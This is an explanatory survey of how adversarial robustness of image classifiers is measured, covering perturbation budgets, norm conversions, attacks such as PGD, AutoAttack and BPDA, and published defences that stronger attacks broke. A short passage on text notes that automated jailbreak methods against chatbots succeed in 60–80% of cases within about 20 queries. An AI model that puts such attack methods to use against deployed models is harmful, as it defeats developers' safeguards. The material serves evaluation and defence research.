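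In the budget 8/255, the 255 is the number of steps in a colour value, but the reason for the 8 is less clear. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) credits the 2017 adversarial training paper by Mądry and colleagues with making 8/255 the standard on CIFAR-10. Other papers in the following years used 2/255 or 4/255. Risse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, nobody had given reasons for any of the customary budgets. The choice of 8/255 looks like a convention that persisted, and RobustBench has since used it for its main CIFAR-10 ranking.

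A fixed budget makes models from different groups comparable and long-run trends visible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets that varied in size and quality, all for a budget of 8/255. They fitted formulas that predict robustness from the amount of computation. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

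The disadvantage is that developers can train models specifically for the benchmark's budget. Adversarial training also requires a budget, and developers normally choose the one the benchmark uses. A training method could then push the decision boundary only just past that distance from each image. In the extreme case, the result would look like Model A, whose accuracy under attack is 80% just below 6/255 and zero just above.

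Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this in networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1. They saw no such change for CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, so the evidence is weak. A score at a single budget could not have revealed the change in slope, yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

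### Converting between norms

A radius in one norm always implies some radius in another, though often a very small one. Let d be the number of values in the image. Each squared change is at most ‖δ‖∞², and there are d of them, so

‖δ‖₂² = Σ δᵢ² ≤ d × ‖δ‖∞², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

If no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below r changes the answer, then no perturbation with an ℓ∞ length below r/√d does either, where d is the number of input values. The factor √d cannot be improved in general, because the ℓ2 length is exactly √d times the ℓ∞ length when every value changes by the same amount.

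CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.0090, or 2.3/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. ImageNet images have 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only 0.33/255. An ordinary image file could not store a change this small, because pixel values change in steps of 1/255. An ℓ2 radius of 3, the larger budget that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet, guarantees about 2/255.

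No change to a single input value can exceed the perturbation's ℓ2 length, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. It cannot guarantee a larger ℓ2 radius, because an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can use all of it on one value.

The conversion can also change which of two models is more robust. The linear classifier used earlier had weights (3, 4) and a score of 5 at the input (1, 0.5), which gave it an ℓ2 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 5/7. A second classifier with weights (5, 0) has the same score and ℓ2 radius at that input, but its ℓ∞ radius is 5/5 = 1. Risse and colleagues show that for any linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve, by a factor that depends on the weights. The curves of two linear classifiers may therefore cross in one norm and not in another. For neural networks, changing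 the norm can also change the shape of the curve.

### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

These conversions give the worst case. To find out what happens on real networks, someone has to attack them in each norm. The following robust accuracies come from Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, with the strongest version of their ensemble:

| Norm used in adversarial training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
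|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest area under the ℓ∞ curve) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18, same developers) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The first model still classifies 62.7% of images correctly under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although its ℓ∞ robustness guarantees almost nothing at that budget. It has almost no robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, which can concentrate on a few values. The two ResNet-18 models provide the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and developers. Training for ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 13 points and raised ℓ1 robustness by 39 points. The model trained for all three norms is no more robust in its weakest norm than the ℓ2 model is, though the two come from different groups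 and probably differ in other ways.

Measured against the distances between images, which offer a rough common scale, the ℓ1 budget of 12 is milder than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and is the mildest of the three in the table. In 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images of different classes were 130.77 apart in ℓ1, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 0.27 in ℓ∞. The budgets are 9%, 14% and 12% of those distances.

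Talluri's *AUTO-ART*, published in April 2026, finds a smaller effect. For ten models from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ figure, and accuracy averaged over norms was 12.3 points below it. (The abstract gives 23.5 as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap was 11.2.) In Scionis and colleagues' data, 11 of the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ lost 36 to 59 points between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The twelfth had no robust accuracy in any of the three norms. Talluri tested ℓ1 budgets only up to 10 and with a single attack, which may account for much of the difference. In both studies, ℓ∞-trained models are weakest against ℓ1 attacks, but the size of the drop depends on the ℓ1 budget and the attack.

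Norms also don't cover many ways of altering an image. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three of the types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and the others included shifting pixels, stretching the image, changing its colours and tampering with its JPEG compression. They scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained specifically against the same attack. The highest average score was 67.76, and a different model had the highest worst-case score, 3.30.

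Dai and colleagues conclude that in the worst case every model does worse than random guessing or a classifier that always answers "cat". The test is very demanding because one failure among 180 combinations of attack and strength decides the score, and none of the models had trained on all nine attack types. Spatial changes were generally the hardest to resist. The best model against image stretching averaged only 38.48 over the 20 strengths. The very low worst-case scores may therefore reflect spatial changes more than differences between norms.

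### When the label no longer survives

A large enough perturbation can change an image's true class, for example from cat to dog. Robust accuracy still compares the model's answer with the original label, so it counts "cat" as correct and "dog" as an error, even though "dog" is now the right answer. Interpreting robust accuracy therefore requires knowing how large the budget can be before the true class changes.

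The distance between classes is one limit on the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each, and no classifier can give it both labels. The conflict is therefore unavoidable once the budget reaches D/2, not D as Risse and colleagues state. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance is 0.27, and half of that is about 34/255, well above the standard budget of 8/255. For German traffic signs the smallest distance is 0.07, and half of that is about 9/255, so a budget of 8/255 would be just below the limit.

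These limits are too generous, however, because an attacker can create images that are not in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how well people classify images altered at a budget of 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each of these altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images.

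An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to where their formulas predict networks will stop improving. The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and the estimate rests on the untested assumption that people would correctly classify all 7,371 that it got right. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. That correction is probably too generous, because it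 removes images only from among the network's errors. Some of the 7,371 may also have lost their original class, and the network's answers on those would be wrong.

There were only three raters, and they were not very independent because they came from the team that built the network. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered images, so some of the 727 may be difficult pictures. Still, each rater's accuracy dropped by at least 21% from unaltered to altered images. This suggests that 100% is probably not the right target at 8/255, though the evidence for a ceiling of exactly 90% is much weaker.

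Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite error, in which altering an image changes its true class to another real class but the model's answer stays the same. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3. The study used MNIST because no other image dataset had models that withstood large perturbations at the time.

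Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits within each perturbation limit and asked a group of people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the group agreed on a new digit.

| ℓ∞ budget | Made by a program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On digits altered within that budget, the network agreed with the human labels for 60% of those altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are almost exactly 100% minus the success rates, because the network nearly always kept its original answer, as the proof required, and was wrong whenever the digit had changed. A budget of 0.4 had looked acceptable based on distances between images, since it is below 0.44, half the smallest ℓ∞ distance (0.88) between MNIST digits of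 different classes.

A smaller budget does not fully resolve the mismatch between norms and human perception. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which an ℓ2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. For such an image, a budget below 19 excludes some harmless changes, and a budget above it requires a robust model to label the pineapple a goldfinch. They also prove that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

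They predicted that the conflict would appear on harder datasets once models became robust enough on them. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that this has happened on CIFAR-10.

### Small perturbations as a security model

Another objection is that hardly any real attacker has to keep changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply, with a rough outline as the bare minimum. The attackers who got past the phishing-page detector described earlier did not have to keep their changes small. Cullen and colleagues add that a rotated or shifted image is unlikely to fall within a norm budget. They say norms are popular because the same definition suits many kinds of system, attacks are easy to construct,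 and small norms roughly match what people fail to notice.

The usual reply is Carlini and colleagues' argument, mentioned earlier, that small perturbations are a minimal test. Risse and colleagues say much the same. The results across norms and attack types show that little can be concluded from a model passing this test.

Dai and colleagues found that changes that improve robustness to small perturbations only partly help against other attacks. Training on a million synthetic images raised the average score over all their attacks but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Larger networks, which earlier studies had found to be more robust within a norm budget, often did worse against the full range of attacks.

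The reply also depends on the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on MNIST, a model whose prediction changed whenever the true class did would fail the test on many images, so withstanding every perturbation is no longer a minimum requirement. The argument works best for budgets at which people hardly ever change their answer. The human study suggests that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is already slightly too large to meet that condition.

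### Budgets for text

Researchers have no agreed norm for measuring changes to text. Text is a sequence of discrete words or word fragments, so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount. Counting changed words is the closest equivalent of the ℓ0 norm, but inserting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. With chatbots, there is often no original text to stay close to. The attacker can write any prompt that makes the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak.

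Researchers therefore tend to report attack success as a function of the attacker's effort. Talluri's literature review cites one automated method that succeeds in 60–80% of cases with about 20 queries to the model, and another with a 20% higher success rate at 46% lower cost. A success rate is incomplete without the number of attempts, just as robust accuracy on images is incomplete without the perturbation budget ε. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since later ones can build on earlier ones.

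An image budget defines a fixed set of permitted inputs, so researchers can ask whether any of them causes an error, and sometimes prove that none does. A limit on effort, such as 20 queries, restricts how long the attacker searches but doesn't fix the set of inputs. To define true robust accuracy for text, researchers first have to specify that set, for example as all versions of a sentence in which certain words are replaced by listed synonyms. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that controlling a model's behaviour over the enormous space of possible images and texts may be even harder than solving adversarial examples for images.

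## How the result depends on the strength of the attack

Empirical robust accuracy depends on both the perturbation budget, which sets the allowed changes to an image, and how well the attack searches among those changes. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, increasing the attack from seven to twenty gradient steps lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. A released network from the same paper scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. For some other defences, a better search has lowered robust accuracy from 75% to zero.

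### One gradient step

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model favours the correct label y less. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once. It computes the gradient at the original image and moves every input value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

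For each input value, the sign is +1, −1 or 0.

This attack is exact on the linear classifier used earlier, which has weights (3, 4) and gives the input (1, 0.5) a score of 5. The loss rises as the score falls, so both signs are −1 and the attack returns (1 − ε, 0.5 − ε). The score there is

3(1 − ε) + 4(0.5 − ε) = 5 − 7ε,

which turns negative once ε exceeds 5/7. That is the ℓ∞ robust radius, so the attack succeeds at every budget for which an adversarial example exists.

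A neural network's gradient, unlike a linear classifier's, changes from point to point, so the best direction at the original image may be useless further out. The single step can also overshoot. If only changes between 3/255 and 5/255 in that direction cause an error, an attack with a budget of 8/255 misses them, and the image counts as robust.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the size of the error. An adversarially trained network for 100 ImageNet classes scored 61.72% against one step at a budget of 4/255 and 50.94% against ten smaller steps. The gap can be far larger, because a weak form of adversarial training can distort a network's gradient near each training image so that a single step is ineffective. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against using the one-step attack on its own.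 Its inventors meant it to illustrate how linear neural networks are, not to serve as a strong test.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step. Starting from the original image or a random point within the budget, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back into the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π cuts each value back to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length 1, and Π shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer than that.

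On the linear classifier, each step of size 0.2 lowers the score by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The score falls from its original 5 to 3.6, 2.2, 0.8 and then −0.6, so the attack succeeds at the fourth step. A tester who stopped after three steps would report the input as robust, although the attack had used only 0.6 of its budget of 0.8.

A tester has to choose the number of steps, their size and the number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues write that with a budget of 8/255 and steps of one colour level, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though attacking one defence took a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

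Restarts help because the search climbs to the nearest peak of the loss, which may be too low to cause an error. A search from another random point may reach a higher peak, and the attack on an image succeeds if any of the searches causes an error. According to Carlini and colleagues, using at least ten starting points has worked well in practice.

More steps do not always make an attack stronger. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, below the value that a better search could reach. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget to cross the whole permitted range. At set points (after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps, and so on), if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the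 loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.00%. Both used the same loss, and changing the loss had a larger effect.

### The choice of loss

Attackers usually start with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the model's probability for that class is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy is −log p_y. Its gradient is

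−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is also close to 0.

Suppose an image has logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the loss gradient is −0.156∇z₁ + 0.114∇z₂ + 0.042∇z₃, which PGD can follow. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 leaves the highest logit the same for every input, so no prediction or robust radius changes. But the image's logits are now 300, 100 and 0, and the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot hold a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for both wrong classes and exactly 1 for the correct one. The gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD stays where it started. Measured robust accuracy rises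 towards clean accuracy, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs, 79.67% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 40.22% against the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. The network's designers had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently used a more suitable attack.

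*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced an alternative, the Carlini–Wagner margin loss:

M(x, y) = max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes.

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. For the image above, it is −2 before the multiplication and −200 after it. The gradient becomes 100 times longer but keeps its direction, so the sign steps do not change. The original Carlini–Wagner attack combines this loss with a penalty on the perturbation's length and adjusts the penalty's weight by binary search to find the smallest change that causes an error. The margin loss also works within PGD. For Croce and Hein's 43 models, it lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42% with the same fixed-step attack.

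The margin loss still grows with the logits, so an extreme multiplier could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein remove this dependence by dividing one difference between logits by another. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the maximum is again over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the example it is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. On average the DLR did about as well as the margin loss, but its failures were milder. The margin loss overstated one model's robust accuracy by as much as 21 points compared with the DLR, and never beat it by more than 5.

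### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance so that testers have nothing to tune. The last column shows the largest amount by which each attack, used alone, overstated a model's robust accuracy compared with the best of the four.

| Attack | How it searches | Largest overstatement |
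|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps towards any wrong class | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Up to 5,000 random changes, using only the model's scores | 70 points |

Three of the four attacks, if used alone, would have given a badly wrong robustness estimate for at least one model. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

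The targeted versions are included because an attack that lowers the correct class's score can stall where one that raises a particular wrong class's score would not. On one network, robust accuracy was 35.93% under DLR attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes, compared with 48.41% under five untargeted runs with different starting points.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Gradient masking also arises when a defence contains an operation that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before passing it to the linear classifier. The input (1, 0.5) keeps its score of 5. Rounding removes any tiny change to either coordinate, so the gradient is zero and PGD finds no adversarial example at any budget. But the rounding has only increased the ℓ∞ robust radius from 0.71 to 0.75. If both coordinates fall by 0.76, the rounded input is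 (0, −0.5) and the score is −2.

Athalye and colleagues use a differentiable stand-in for the rounding, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack computes the model's output with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. In the example, this restores the gradient of the linear classifier, and the attack again moves both coordinates down. With a budget of 0.8, it succeeds by reaching (0.2, −0.3), which rounds to (0, −0.5). The stand-in makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

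Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they report for adversarial training without the encoding.

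Random defences need a different remedy. If a model changes at random between runs, the gradient from one run may point in a direction that does not help on the next. The attacker can average over n runs with independent random choices r₁, …, rₙ:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(xₖ, y; rᵢ).

Expectation over Transformation attacks a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over several runs, to find perturbations that work for most of the random choices. It often needs few runs, and ten were enough against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

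Another defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for many of these random choices at once, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random sizes and positions and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

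A long chain of computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, which takes so many operations that its designers considered a gradient attack on the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the chain when computing gradients and lowered accuracy from 46% to 9%. An attack can also search only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so it never needs that step's gradient.

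An attacker can also do without the model's own gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a method called SPSA. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, measures the loss a short distance h away in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

g = v · (L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / 2h.

SPSA then averages many such estimates. Because h is not infinitely small, the estimate can pick up a slope that tiny steps or jumps hide. But SPSA needs many queries and has several settings that are hard to tune.

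### The wrong objective

A search can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that adds noise to an image and uses the change in the logits to decide whether to reject it. The defence can detect images produced by ordinary PGD, because the model classifies them with abnormally high confidence. It can also detect images produced by an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, because they lie just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class.

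Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Every altered image fooled the classifier. The defence's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples, but its two versions detected 17% and 10% of these. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%. The designers had already tried averaging, but with the usual objective. Even a perfect search using that objective would have produced images that the classifier labelled with suspiciously high confidence.

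### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attack but had no proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training, and one of them had a reported accuracy of only about 15% at half the usual budget.

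Uesato and colleagues tested five defences in the same year. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to under 10%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 36% to under 1% for the random resizing defence, from 15% to 0% for a set of image transformations, and from 75% to 0% for a network that removes noise from images. Only adversarial training kept roughly its original accuracy, 47%. The starting figures differ from Athalye and colleagues' because the test conditions differed. Three of the broken defences appear in both studies. Athalye and colleagues mostly used stand-ins and averaged gradients, while Uesato and colleagues estimated slopes from the model's scores. Both teams reached nearly the same low accuracies, so it is unlikely that either result was an accident of one attack's implementation.

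Reported robust accuracies were still often too high in 2020, despite better testing habits. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model's paper had used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result with much less computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, using averaged gradients, and all nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. Models trained with ordinary adversarial training typically lost only a few points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, for instance, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

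Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them using only known techniques. Almost none of the defences published in 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, but a third had by 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. But many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. One model passed its output through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. Removing this step broke the defence.

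Another of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient doesn't reflect. The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the slope of the loss over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack.

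These counts come from selected defences, so they can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, though they did so before knowing which ones they could break, and Croce and Hein were limited to models they could obtain or retrain. Still, four studies using different methods found that adversarially trained models lose a modest amount of robust accuracy under stronger attacks, while most defences that change the input or the architecture to hinder attacks lose nearly all of it.

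Combining adversarial training with another defense can work worse than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All. Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, so if the added defense weakens the attack used in training, the network learns from examples that are too easy.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 99 entries. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any attack, and ranks models by the latter. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is first with 73.71% on both measures. An undefended network is last with 0%.

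*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes from its leaderboard the kinds of model that AutoAttack evaluates least reliably, which are those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during classification. These defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and no standard test has proved reliable for them.

Even so, later attacks have lowered some scores substantially. Three of these models add a component to an existing adversarially trained network. MeanSparse is an operator that simplifies a network's internal values, and a neural ODE block is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The first column of numbers shows the original network's lowest known accuracy.

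| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the addition seemed to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but the later attack reversed that conclusion. Without that attack, the first model would be at the top of the leaderboard. The attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, Auto-PGD used a differentiable stand-in for the new operator. For the neural ODE model, the attacker added perturbations computed on the original network, which had no neural ODE block to obstruct the gradient.

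AutoAttack lowered accuracy most for a k-Winners-Take-All model, from the 52.4% its designers had reported to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one brought accuracy down to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

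For 83 of the 99 entries, the leaderboard lists no result below AutoAttack's, and for another 12 the difference is less than 0.4 points. This suggests that AutoAttack is accurate for most models that meet the rules, especially plain adversarially trained ones. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because an entry may have no lower score simply because nobody has tried a tailored attack. (One entry has little room to fall, since a proof puts its true robust accuracy at 32.24% or more and AutoAttack gives 32.64%.)

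### Checks for a weak evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turn these and others into routine checks. Each check compares attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. If the stronger attack does worse than the weaker one, something is wrong with it. Results in the expected order don't show that the stronger attack is working properly, because both attacks may be weak.

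| What should happen | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps hardly changes the result | A search that has stopped for lack of a gradient, which more steps cannot help |
| With no limit on the perturbation, the attack always succeeds | An attack that works only when it can make large changes |
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | An attack that is too weak at every budget |
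| Many steps succeed more often than one | Many steps that all follow a misleading gradient |
| White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones | A poor choice of loss, if the black-box attack is weaker still |
| Random sampling finds no errors that the attack missed | Adversarial examples too rare to hit by chance |

The model with multiplied logits passes the first check because its gradient is zero, so 200 steps give the same result as 100. It fails the second because PGD cannot move the input, however large the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The original paper on one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already reported a warning sign, since its attacks with a budget of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy on handwritten digits to zero.

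Comparing white-box with black-box attacks would have shown that the designers of thermometer encoding tested it with too weak a white-box attack. Their attack left 80% accuracy, but perturbations computed on a different network left 67%. The same comparison could not have shown that PGD was too weak in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). There, a network scored 61.1% against PGD and 64.9% against the black-box attack SPSA, and a white-box attack like PGD is expected to leave the lower accuracy. What appears to be the same network scores 56.03% under AutoAttack, about 5 points below the PGD figure. The paper did not rely on PGD alone, since Croce and Hein list its reported robust accuracy as 56.30%.

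Comparing attacks image by image helps, because averages can hide images that only the black-box attack breaks. For randomised models, Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails with the randomness removed, it probably contains a mistake. A new attack should also succeed against models that others have already broken.

Popovic and colleagues show that a defence can pass all five of the original tests and still depend on masked gradients. They studied Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. On their 100-class ImageNet task with a budget of 4/255, one noisy network scored 60.60% against ten-step PGD, compared with 50.94% without noise. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network scored 44.50%. All 16 noisy models they tested, across two architectures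 and two budgets, beat their noise-free counterparts against ordinary PGD but did worse than them against averaged gradients. Several earlier papers had treated the five tests as sufficient, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

Carlini and colleagues also warn that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item on their own longer list, while some of the strongest, including Mądry and colleagues', do not. The checks are good at exposing a bad evaluation, and a model that fails one needs to be tested with a better attack before its score means much. Passing them all adds only modest support for the score.

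### Standard and adaptive attacks

A standard attack such as AutoAttack tests every model the same way, so anyone can repeat the result, and the score does not depend on the tester's skill or motivation. This let Croce and Hein test dozens of models and find large errors that the original papers had missed. But designers know the test in advance and can fit a defence to it, perhaps without intending to, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. The three RobustBench models with added components seem to have scored well on the standard attack for reasons other than robustness.

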